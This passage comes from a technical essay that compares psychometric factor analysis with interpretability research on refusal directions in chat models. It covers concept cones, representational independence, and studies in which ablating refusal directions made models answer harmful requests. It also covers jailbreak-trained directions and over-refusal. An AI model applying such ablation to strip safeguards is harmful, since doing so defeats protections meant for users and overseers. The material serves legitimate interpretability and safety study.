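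Spearman considered whether the people who ranked the village children might share prejudices, and his checks suggested that any such effect was small. In another group, the correlation between sensory discrimination and intelligence was -0.25, but it became +0.41 after he corrected for measurement error and the children's ages.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general check: measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Different methods should give similar results for the same trait, which they called convergent validity, and should distinguish different traits, which they called discriminant validity. Two measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of two traits by the same method.

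For example, suppose psychologists measure sociability and diligence, which are unrelated, using a questionnaire and a friend's rating. Each score has a loading of 0.6 on its trait and 0.6 on its method:

| | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Sociability, friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.36 | | |
| Sociability, friend | 0.36 | 0 | |
| Diligence, friend | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

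The first principal component weights all four scores equally and accounts for 43% of their variance, even though no general trait exists. Campbell and Fiske's check detects this because scores that share only a method correlate as strongly as scores that share only a trait.

Researchers could apply the same check to activation directions. They could extract vectors for refusal and another behavior, such as flattery, from open-ended requests, then do the same with multiple-choice questions. The two refusal vectors should resemble each other more than either resembles the flattery vector from the same question format. Li and colleagues found a component in the vectors for six supposedly different internal states. They suspect it records that someone has modified the prompt, which would make it a method factor.

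The evidence on convergence is mixed. The early refusal vector from multiple-choice answers did not carry over to open-ended replies, but vectors from differently worded prompts steered about equally well on average, even when they pointed in different directions. The check should therefore compare the vectors' effects as well as their angles.

### What carries over to activation directions

The analogy between $g$ and a refusal direction is strongest for the step that extracts them. A general component appears whenever all the correlations between the tests are positive, but the tests might have correlated negatively. A difference of means gives one direction for any two groups whose averages differ, so finding a direction is even weaker evidence of a single mechanism than finding a general component.

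Selection affects both fields in different ways, and in psychology it enters through the choice of tests. In one of Shalizi's random examples, a single factor described 56% of the variance in five imaginary tests, and dropping the test that fit worst raised this to 68%. Shalizi suspects that real tests are filtered in a similar way, because psychologists are unlikely to accept a new intelligence test that correlates poorly with the old ones.

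Interpretability researchers choose the prompts, which correspond to the people in a psychological study. In the 2024 refusal study, the prompts were either harmful or harmless, with few borderline cases. This is like testing only the best and worst students in a school, which would make almost any two subjects correlate more strongly than they do across the whole school. But interpretability researchers can write new prompts that vary one property at a time, which psychologists cannot do with people.

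Unlike $g$, which describes differences between people, a refusal direction describes how one model responds to different prompts. The warning that a factor may not correspond to a mechanism inside any individual therefore applies less directly to refusal.

The most important difference is that researchers can steer along a direction or ablate it, while psychologists cannot do the same to $g$. Borsboom's first condition is trivial for a direction, since every activation has a projection on every direction. To meet his second, a realist must show that the differences in projection that ordinary prompts produce cause the differences in behavior. Interventions bear directly on this, but steering alone does not settle it, because it can create a pathway the model does not normally use.

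Freiesleben considers whether interpretability could support realism about a language model's abilities. He finds the evidence too fragmentary for complex abilities such as reasoning, because most of the mechanisms researchers have found concern narrow matters such as particular places or addition. Refusal is narrower than reasoning, so it is a better candidate for realism.

Interventions change the meaning of Thomson's problem but do not remove it. Suppose a model has 1,000 perpendicular features related to harm. Each harmful prompt activates a random half of them at strength 1, harmless prompts activate none, and the later layers trigger a refusal if the strengths add up to more than 250. The difference of means points equally along all 1,000 features and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each harmful activation. Ablating this direction on a harmful prompt reduces the total from 500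 to 0, so the model stops refusing. Adding the difference of means to a harmless prompt's activation raises the total to 500, so the model refuses.

In Thomson's model of the mind, the total of the bonds has no effect of its own, but in this imaginary network the later layers compute the total and act on it. The total therefore does cause refusal, and a realist about the direction would be right at that layer. But the direction would not show that the model has a single internal representation of harm. To discover the 1,000 features, researchers would have to compare individual prompts or ablate features separately.

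## Factor indeterminacy: when many different factors fit the same data

Even if Spearman was right that a single general factor causes the correlations between mental tests, the tests would not determine exactly how much of the factor each person has. This would be true even if psychologists tested everyone on Earth and knew every loading exactly. Psychologists call this factor indeterminacy.

### More unknowns than scores

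For $p$ tests, Spearman's one-factor model is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, p .$$

If the scores and $g$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the specific part $s_i$ has variance $1 - \lambda_i^2$.

For each person, the model gives $p$ equations with $p+1$ unknowns, $g$ and the $p$ specific parts $s_i$. Adding any amount $t$ to a person's $g$ and subtracting $\lambda_i t$ from each $s_i$ leaves the scores unchanged.

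Requiring the unknowns to be uncorrelated across people narrows the choice, but it also makes it impossible to calculate $g$ from the scores. If $g$ were a weighted sum of the scores, every $s_i$ would be one too, and all $p+1$ unknowns would fit in a space of $p$ dimensions, which is impossible because $p+1$ uncorrelated variables need $p+1$ dimensions. Johnson (2014) proves algebraically in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* that no weighted sum of the scores can be a common factor.

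The best one can do is the weighted sum that correlates most strongly with $g$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{1+S} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i^2}\, x_i , \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\lambda_i^2}{1-\lambda_i^2} .$$

Each term of $S$ divides the variance that $g$ contributes to a test by the variance specific to that test. The squared correlation between $g$ and $\hat g$ is $S/(1+S)$, which is also the variance of $\hat g$. Since $g$ must have variance 1, something has to supply the rest. Every valid factor has the form

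$$g' = \hat g + u ,$$

where $u$ has variance $1/(1+S)$ and is uncorrelated with all the scores. Nothing else about $u$ matters. The new specific parts, $x_i - \lambda_i g'$, are uncorrelated with $g'$ and with each other, as the model requires.

In the earlier example of four tests that all correlate 0.5, each squared loading is 0.5, so $S = 4$ and $u$ needs a variance of 0.2. A coin toss can supply this variance if we add 0.45 to a person's $\hat g$ for heads and subtract 0.45 for tails. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on every test has $\hat g = 1.13$, so their general factor is either 1.58 or 0.68. The resulting variable meets every condition above, although it has a correlation of 0.45 with the coin. Requiring $g$ to be normally distributed would exclude the coin, but a random draw from a normal distribution would work just as well.

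### How much two valid factors can differ

If $\hat g + u$ is a valid factor, so is $\hat g - u$. Their correlation is the variance of $\hat g$ minus the variance of $u$:

$$\frac{S}{1+S} - \frac{1}{1+S} = \frac{2S}{1+S} - 1 .$$

No two valid factors can have a lower correlation than this. The result depends heavily on the number and quality of the tests:

| Number of tests | Squared loading of each | $S$ | Squared correlation of the factor with its best estimate | Lowest correlation between two valid factors |
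|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With four weak tests, two factors can fit the same data perfectly and be uncorrelated with each other. If $S$ is below 1, they can even correlate negatively, so people who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other. Johnson's example has four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The squared correlation between the factor and its best estimate is 0.74, so two valid factors can have a correlation as low as 0.48.

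A second-order general factor is often more indeterminate. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* that such a factor rests on only a few lower-order factors, which are themselves uncertain. In the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, the verbal and spatial factors correlated at 0.51. The general version of the formula gives the second-order $g$ a squared correlation of only 0.57 with its best estimate, so two valid versions of $g$ can correlate as low as 0.14.

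### From Wilson to Maraun

The mathematician Edwin Wilson discovered the problem when he read Spearman's *The Abilities of Man* (1927). He tried to explain it to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. Wilson pointed out in a 1928 review of the book that more than one variable could serve as $g$.

In the early 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split $g$ into a determinate part, the $\hat g$ above, and an indeterminate part, $u$, and showed how to construct rival factors by changing $u$. He also showed that $u$ vanishes as the number of tests approaches infinity. Spearman defended the uniqueness of $g$ in papers of 1933 and 1934. According to *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s* (Steiger, 1979), psychologists then largely forgot the subject as they adopted methods with several factors.

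In 1955, Louis Guttman extended the earlier results on factor indeterminacy to several correlated factors. He proposed measuring the problem by the lowest correlation between two valid versions of the same factor. Peter Schönemann revived the debate in the 1970s. In 1972, he and Wang derived bounds on the average of these lowest correlations for a set of factors, and used empirical examples to show how much indeterminacy could matter in practice.

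Guttman's measure was controversial because it makes the same data look much worse. In the second row of the table, a squared correlation of 0.50 with the best estimate looks like mediocre measurement, while a correlation of 0 between two valid factors looks as if psychologists have measured nothing in particular. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, rejected Guttman's measure, arguing that a factor is "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". If only one factor exists, its correlation with another is irrelevant, and all that matters is how well the scores predict it.

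### One uncertain variable or many variables

In the 1980s David Bartholomew, who later helped revive Thomson's bonds model, gave this position its fullest defense. As Peeters summarizes it, he argued that psychologists had mistaken a random variable for an unknown constant. Bartholomew, Knott and Moustaki (2011), in *Latent Variable Models and Factor Analysis*, accordingly start from probability distributions, one for the factor and one for the scores given the factor. With one factor and normal distributions, Bayes's rule then gives

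$$g \mid x \;\sim\; N\!\left(\hat g,\ \frac{1}{1+S}\right).$$

The person with $\hat g = 1.13$ has a 95% chance of having a true value between about 0.3 and 2.0. On this view, the many solutions are the values that one uncertain quantity might have. Similarly, an inaccurate thermometer leaves a range of possible temperatures for a room, although the room has only one.

Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, replied that this assumes what it needs to prove. He argued that only the model's equations define what counts as a common factor of a set of tests. If the equations fit, infinitely many variables meet that definition, and each is a common factor in the full sense. He traced the belief in a single hidden factor to metaphors and other meanings of the word "factor" that are not part of the model. On his account, the thermometer comparison fails because physicists can say what temperature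 is without mentioning the thermometer.

The journal *Multivariate Behavioral Research* published Maraun's paper with commentaries from both sides, who did not reach agreement. According to one reply, if indeterminacy ruled out the factor model, it would also rule out nearly all the technology of psychological measurement. That consequence would be serious, but it would not show that Maraun was wrong.

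Which side is right depends on whether anything outside the equations identifies the factor. If $g$ is a property of the brain that causes test scores, the coin-toss factor isn't $g$, since coins don't cause test scores. Only one of the valid factors is then the real one, and Bartholomew's account of the uncertainty is correct. But a psychologist who has no such cause in mind has only the equations, and infinitely many variables satisfy them. Carroll's defense of factors as abstractions therefore avoids reification but doesn't specify which variable the abstraction is.

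### What happens as the number of tests grows

Peeters generalizes Piaggio's limit to any number of factors, correlated or not, as long as the number stays finite. If $\Lambda$ is the matrix of loadings, $\Phi$ the correlations between the factors and $\Psi$ the covariance matrix of the specific parts, the uncertainty that remains about the factors after observing the scores is

$$\left(\Phi^{-1} + \Lambda^\top \Psi^{-1} \Lambda\right)^{-1} .$$

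With one factor and uncorrelated specific parts, this is $1/(1+S)$. Peeters proves that, under several assumptions, it shrinks to zero if and only if the number of observed variables grows to infinity. The same factor model must still hold as variables are added, and other assumptions must already have fixed the loadings and the axes. Each factor must influence a constant fraction of the variables. The nonzero loadings, adjusted for specific variance, must stay above some minimum size and must not cancel each other out exactly. The scores need not be normally distributed.

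Loadings can be very small if there are enough of them. If every squared loading is 0.01, it takes 9,801 tests to reach a squared correlation of 0.99. But without a minimum size, adding tests may not be enough. If the squared loadings are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, $S$ never exceeds 1.61, and the squared correlation stays below 0.62 however many tests one adds.

The assumption that the same factors persist is hardest to justify in psychology. Steiger's 1994 review, *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, had already called earlier arguments of this kind circular because they make assumptions about tests that nobody has given yet. He expected that new tests would almost certainly not fit the old factors. Peeters accepts that the model may not suit traditional behavioral surveys and recommends it for data with very many variables, such as high-resolution images.

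Peeters also argues that when the model describes how the data arose, a successful estimate justifies belief in the factor: "if it works, it works." The condition matters because a factor can be almost fully determinate without causing anything. If 100 tests each draw on a random half of Thomson's bonds, the sum of the scores has a squared correlation of about 0.99 with the total of all the bonds, the same figure as in the table for 100 tests of a true common cause. Adding tests can therefore identify the factor without showing that it causes the scores.

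### Activations are observed in full

A projection on a direction in a model's activations does not have the indeterminacy of $g$. Researchers can read every coordinate of an activation, and the projection is a weighted sum of those coordinates. Steiger calls such a sum a component, which stays within the space of the observed variables, whereas a factor must go beyond that space by an arbitrary amount. The first principal component of a set of test scores is also a component in this sense, so each person's value on it is exact. A prompt's projection on the refusal direction is exact in the same way, with no $u$ left to choose.

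The same is not true of every number that researchers use to describe language models. The dominant factor that Kearns examined came from a limited collection of benchmark scores, so each model's value on such a factor is uncertain in the same way as a person's $g$. Peeters finds another case in variational autoencoders, networks that describe data using a small number of unobserved variables. These networks sometimes undergo posterior collapse, in which the data does not narrow down the unobserved variables at all. Peeters treats this as the extreme case of factor indeterminacy, where $S$ is 0.

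Indeterminacy can return for activations if a researcher treats the projection as an estimate of something unobserved, such as how dangerous a request is. Having many coordinates would reduce the problem if the parts of them that the factor doesn't explain were uncorrelated. In that case, if a factor had a squared loading of 0.01 on each of 4,096 coordinates, its squared correlation with the best estimate would be 0.976, and any two valid factors would correlate at least 0.95.

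But activations probably violate the assumptions. Peeters requires fewer than half as many factors as observed variables, while superposition allows a network to represent more features than it has coordinates. Two properties may also shift the activations along exactly the same line. Suppose danger $a$ and rudeness $b$ are uncorrelated, have equal variance, and affect every coordinate in the same proportions:

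$$x_i = \lambda_i (a + b) + s_i .$$

Even with infinitely many coordinates, we could recover only the sum $a + b$, which has a squared correlation of 0.5 with each property. Later layers that receive only this activation cannot separate the two properties either. The direction could still control refusal, but we would have no more reason to call it a "danger direction" than a "rudeness direction".

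Factor analysis does offer a practical warning about such labels. Steiger complains that psychologists name factors by their loadings, although the weights in $\hat g$ determine what the estimate contains. The loadings describe how the scores change with the factor, so they correspond to what Fel and colleagues call the pattern, while the weights correspond to the filter. In Johnson's example, the first test's loading is 1.3 times the second's, but its weight is 2.4 times as large. Projecting on the difference of means and projecting on a probe's direction likewise give different quantities. Both are exact, so a researcher needs to specify which one a claim concerns.

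### Scores, axes and steering vectors

Factor indeterminacy differs from rotational indeterminacy, the free choice of axes that Gould used against $g$. Rotation needs at least two factors. In a one-factor model, only the sign can change, but it still has the full problem of factor indeterminacy. Principal components can have rotational indeterminacy without factor indeterminacy. One can rotate the first two components freely within their plane, and every person's position on any chosen axis remains exact.

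Factor indeterminacy also differs from the case where several steering vectors produce the same measured effect. In that case, the researcher knows the activations and has fixed the axes, but doesn't know which vector is responsible for the effect. In factor indeterminacy, the unknown is a person's value on a factor. The two may be confused because their algebra is similar. One can change $g$ and the specific parts together without changing any score, and one can sometimes change a steering vector without changing the output to first order.

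| Problem | What remains open | What would help | Does it affect a claimed behavior direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor indeterminacy | Each person's value on the factor | More tests of the same factor | No, unless the projection stands for something unobserved |
| Rotational indeterminacy | The axes within a space of several dimensions | A reason to prefer some axes, such as simple structure or separate effects | Not if there is one direction, but yes if there are several |
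| Equivalent steering vectors | Which vector accounts for the effect | More varied prompts and measures of behavior, and a check of which directions ordinary prompts use | Yes |

The last row matters most for the refusal direction, because steering and ablation don't show whether other vectors have the same effects. If other vectors do, the choice of axes is also a problem. Two directions that both control refusal span a plane, and a researcher who wants to give each a separate meaning, such as "harm" and "refusal", needs evidence that they have different effects.

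## Searches that found several refusal directions

A difference of means cannot reveal a second refusal direction at the same layer and token position, so finding one requires another method. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent. They adjusted a random vector until it could both induce and suppress refusal with few side effects, requirements similar to those Arditi and colleagues had set for their direction.

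The search covered seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating a single learned direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference of means, but lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 55.8 without intervention, 47.8 with the difference of means ablated and 51.4 with the learned direction ablated. On average, the drop was 40% smaller with the learned direction, though every model's score still fell. Part of the TruthfulQA drop in the 2024 study therefore probably came from something in the difference of means that models don't need for refusing.

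### Concept cones

To find several directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every non-negative combination of them controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

They call this set a concept cone. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. They excluded negative coefficients because adding $-b_1$ would work against refusal.

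They tested each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it at random and ablating each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In cones with more dimensions, however, the worst vectors were much less effective, and more of the sampled vectors had little effect. The basis vectors, which form the edges of the cone, tended to fail first. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, and most vectors induced it even in the larger cones.

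Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models supported larger cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 coordinates in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leave room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal.

### Whether one direction could explain a cone

Suppose a model has only one refusal direction $d$, and each basis vector contains an equal part of it:

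$$d = \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_N}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

Each basis vector then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $d$, the most that the bound on squared cosines allows if all are equal. Any other unit vector in the cone has the form $\sum s_i b_i$, where the $s_i$ are non-negative and their squares add up to 1. Its cosine with $d$ is

$$\frac{s_1 + \dots + s_N}{\sqrt{N}} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

because such numbers always add up to at least 1. In a five-dimensional cone, every vector therefore has a cosine of at least 0.45 with $d$. Adding any of them moves the activation toward refusal, so a cone of vectors that induce refusal is what we might find in a model with a single mechanism.

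Ablation is a harder test. If harmful prompts shift the activations only along $d$, ablating a vector that has a cosine of $c$ with $d$ removes a fraction $c^2$ of the shift along $d$:

| Dimensions of the cone | Cosine of an edge vector with $d$ | Share removed by ablating an edge vector | Average share removed by ablating a random vector in the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
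| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% | 71% |

The average falls slowly while the edges deteriorate quickly, which resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues observed. The success of most of the 256 vectors is therefore only weak evidence of several mechanisms. The edge vectors are more informative. If ablating one edge of a five-dimensional cone reliably stops refusals, a single direction is a poor explanation, because 80% of the component along $d$ should remain. A single direction is still possible, since the remaining 80% may fall below the model's threshold for refusing. The ablation also applies at every layer, so a small early loss could grow if later layers amplify whatever component they receive.

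Larger models may have larger cones because they have more directions that have little effect, which a search can mix with $d$ without disrupting the model. The cosines in the table don't depend on the length of the activations, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

The search also had two biases. First, it optimized vectors for their effects, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find pathways the model doesn't normally use. Second, Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers and refusals for training by ablating or adding the original difference of means, so the search rewarded vectors for reproducing the effects of that one direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every vector may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

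### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions might seem to be independent, because ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged. If $r^\top v = 0$, then

$$r^\top (x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x .$$

But this equation covers only the activation the researcher edits. Later layers compute their updates from that activation, so they may write less along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues found a learned refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and measured how strongly each direction appeared in the activations on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

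They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}_{\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been ablated throughout the model. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears. In practice, they penalized changes over the first 90% of the layers instead of requiring exact equality.

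With this penalty, they found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference of means and of one another. Ablating any one suppressed more refusals than ablating a random vector, but each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. In one model, ablating the first succeeded on about 36% of harmful requests, compared with 53% to 80% for the difference of means across the seven models. The decline may mean that models have few independent refusal directions, or only that each added constraint makes the search harder.

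These results are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism than the cones are. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ both worked through $d$, ablating $\lambda$ would weaken $d$. Later layers that respond to $d$ would then write less along $d$, and $\mu$ would weaken too. A direction that never appears in the activations would satisfy the condition trivially, but ablating it would have no effect. Two independent directions could still feed into one mechanism in the last tenth of the layers, where the condition does not apply.

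In Gemma 2 2B, ablating independent directions together suppressed more refusals with each direction added. With at least four, it worked better than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers did not produce this gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal. But the gain would also appear if each vector contained a different part of $d$, as in the earlier example, where ablating all five basis vectors removes $d$ completely. Differences of means from neighboring layers may be too similar for a second one to add much.

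They also found that changing a prompt's text can weaken one of the independent directions, even without intervening on the activations.

In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) found several refusal directions that were often closely aligned. They argue that a search for perpendicular vectors may discard such directions.

### Directions that safety training adds

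Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for several directions without comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They took a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that someone has disguised or reworded to get past a model's safety training. They then fitted a linear approximation of how this training had changed the activations at each layer:

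$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b .$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. The singular vectors of $W - I$ therefore give perpendicular directions of change, ordered by the size of the change along each.

One direction dominated, and in later layers it was about as accurate as a probe at predicting whether the model would refuse. Removing the dominant direction found at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play. Removing one of these at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but left its refusals of the others largely intact.

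Pan and colleagues also traced how directions at layer 14 contributed to the dominant one at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 had a relevance score of 0.52, while a smaller direction linked to fictional settings scored -0.11 and another linked to role-playing scored 0.09. This suggests that the model combines several cues in its middle layers into something closer to one decision in later layers. If so, the number of directions depends on the layer, as it did with the 800 code vectors.

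The method measures only what the extra training changed, not everything the model uses to refuse. Pan and colleagues point out that it would miss a feature the model already had, such as recognizing toxic content. Their training data also combined several types of jailbreak, which may explain some of the variety in the directions. They expect more diverse training data to produce more directions.

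### Ablating one direction or several

Because each prompt has its own gradient, a set of prompts can give several directions even when the score is a single number. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used this in a study from July 2026. Winninger fitted a nonlinear classifier $f$ to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, and then averaged the products of its gradients over all $n$ prompts:

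$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

If all the gradients lie along one line, $M$ has rank 1. Otherwise, its eigenvectors give several perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the classifier's output changes along them.

In Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, ablating the first direction led to harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests. Ablating the first three raised this to 62%, and ablating five raised it to 73%. Ablating the difference-of-means direction gave only 7%. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect in this model, so general disruption does not explain the increase. The first direction still mattered most, because ablating the others without it was much less effective.

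Steering gave different results. Adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second induced some refusals but soon made the output meaningless, the third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth had none at all. Winninger is unsure whether this is due to an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of how the model represents refusal.

If the later directions worked by containing part of a single refusal direction, steering should have revealed this more readily than ablation. Steering with a vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction produces 30% of the full first-order effect, but ablating the vector removes only 9% of the component along it. The later directions may instead carry information that supports refusal without triggering it. Or the third and fourth may do very little. Winninger tested the ablation of one, three and five directions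 but not two, so the second may account for most of the jump from 20% to 62%.

The number of directions also depends on the method. In the same model, Winninger's version of the cone search reached only 34% with five directions. Judging the answers was also difficult, and Winninger's two language-model graders agreed only 84% of the time.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, call a behavior $t$-dimensionally steerable if adding directions improves control up to $t$ but little beyond that. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answer was also coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, although several distinct directions worked about equally well.

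This is consistent with the existence of cones, because a behavior can be steered with a single direction even if many directions control it, as long as any one of them is enough. The result conflicts more with Winninger's finding for Qwen 3 8B, but the two studies used different models and different ways of extracting directions.

Wang and colleagues also studied models that refused harmless requests because they had been instructed to refuse everything. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals reliably. But the researchers extracted these directions by comparing activations at the end of refusing and complying answers, whereas for harmful requests they compared activations at the end of the prompts. Part of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the method.

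### Over-refusal

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared correct refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task such as translating a sentence that sounds violent. They counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80% of the variance in each group's activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Over-refusals needed more components throughout the middle layers. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal depends on the task and occupies a larger subspace.

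Their first dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. The components describe all the variation among the prompts, including differences in task and topic, and much of it may have nothing to do with refusal. The small sample does not explain why the analysis needed so many components, since smaller samples tend to need fewer.

A second measure comes closer to the question. Using a larger set of tasks, Maskey and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the resulting set one direction could capture:

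| Kind of refusal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusal | 79.7% | 78.9% | 73.5% |
| Over-refusal | 46.9% | 74.6% | 67.3% |

Only Llama shows a large difference, and noise could explain some of it. Most tasks in the Llama data had fewer than 20 over-refusals, and the over-refusal directions were short, so random errors would distort them more. Suppose six tasks share exactly the same direction, but each measured vector also contains independent noise. One direction captures 83% of the total squared length if the shared part has four times the squared length of the noise, but only 58% if the two are equal.

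The two kinds of refusal also overlap. Ablating the direction for refusals of harmful requests reduced those refusals from 65% to 20%, but also over-refusals from 55% to 25%. A method that adapted the intervention to each task eliminated over-refusals and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%, which supports the claim that the task matters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, using a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal.

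### Why counts of dimensions can mislead

The 80% threshold is a convention, and a different threshold can give a different count. If the first five components account for 70%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the variance, the data have one dimension at a threshold of 70%, three at 80% and five at 90%. Pan and colleagues' measure, which they call effective rank, depends on a threshold in the same way.

Noise can inflate the count much more. Suppose activations have 100 coordinates, each with a noise variance of 1, and a single signal adds a variance of 100 along one direction. The total variance is 200, and the first component accounts for 101 of it. Reaching 80% of the total, or 160, takes another 59 components, so the data appear to have 60 dimensions. If the noise variance were 0.1, the first component alone would account for 91%. Stable rank, which divides the total variance by that of the largest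 component, avoids the threshold and gives about 2 in the noisier case.

A curved path can also look like several dimensions. Suppose one quantity $t$, such as the apparent severity of a request, determines the activation:

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t).$$

If $t$ varies evenly over a full circle, each coordinate accounts for 25% of the variance, so principal component analysis finds four equal components. Only $t$ varies, but no single direction captures it. Whether this counts as one-dimensional depends on whether the term means one underlying quantity or one straight line.

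Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed for factor analysis in 1965, is a useful check against noise. A researcher generates random data with the same number of cases and variables, or shuffles each variable separately to break the correlations, then keeps only the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the corresponding components in the random data. In the earlier example of four tests that all correlate 0.5, the components have variances of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the 80% rule keeps three. Parallel analysis keeps only the first, because with 50 people the largest component of random scores would average a variance of about 1.3 and the second about 1.1.

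*Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* compared several ways of counting dimensions. Variance thresholds were the least accurate, and parallel analysis was the most accurate of the linear methods. Parallel analysis also did as well as or better than some nonlinear methods, even on mildly noisy and curved data, but strongly curved data still requires a nonlinear method. On the path above, parallel analysis would keep no components, because the four components are equally large and none exceeds the largest component of random data.

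For refusal, it would be better to shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" among the prompts within each task than to shuffle the coordinates, because differences in topic and task would also exceed the noise from shuffled coordinates. The researcher would recompute the directions after each shuffle and repeat this many times. Only components larger than those from the shuffled labels would be evidence of further differences between refused and answered prompts. The researcher would then have to steer along these components or ablate them to find out whether the model uses them to refuse.

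## Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction

Chat models refuse for reasons other than harm. They may decline to transcribe a recording they cannot hear, or to answer a question that leaves out essential details. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by kind before averaging them, to find out whether these refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

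Joad and colleagues took 11 sets of prompts from four public collections. Seven sets cover safety or policy topics such as crime, hate speech and professional advice. The other four contain requests that treat the model as a person, leave out information, have no definite answer or need an ability the model lacks. For each set, they computed a difference of means from 32 refused prompts and 32 harmless prompts that the model answered. They used chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

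One of the seven safety sets is labeled "over-refusal", but its direction does not represent over-refusal. The set got this label because it comes from XSTest, a collection that tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. However, the refused side of the set consists of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse.

### Similarity and sampling noise

In Gemma, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions average 0.55 and range from -0.06 to 0.92. They average 0.71 among the seven safety sets and 0.64 among the other four, but only 0.42 between the two groups. The first principal component of the 11 directions accounts for about 61% of their total squared length, and every direction has a positive weight on it. This pattern looks like a general factor shared by all 11 directions plus a separate factor for each group, although a large general component is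 almost inevitable when nearly all the cosines are positive.

Sampling noise could make identical directions look different. Suppose the true difference between refused and harmless prompts has length 10, and the activations within each group have a total variance of 1,600, summed over all coordinates. With 32 prompts per group, the error in each average has an expected squared length of $1600/32 = 50$. A measured difference of means then has an expected squared length of

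$$10^2 + 50 + 50 = 200 .$$

The errors in two independent estimates add nothing on average to their dot product, so its expected value is 100. The expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction is therefore about $100/200 = 0.5$. If both estimates use the same harmless prompts, they share one of the errors, which adds 50 to the expected dot product and raises the expected cosine to about 0.75.

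| True directions | Separate harmless groups | Shared harmless group |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.75 |
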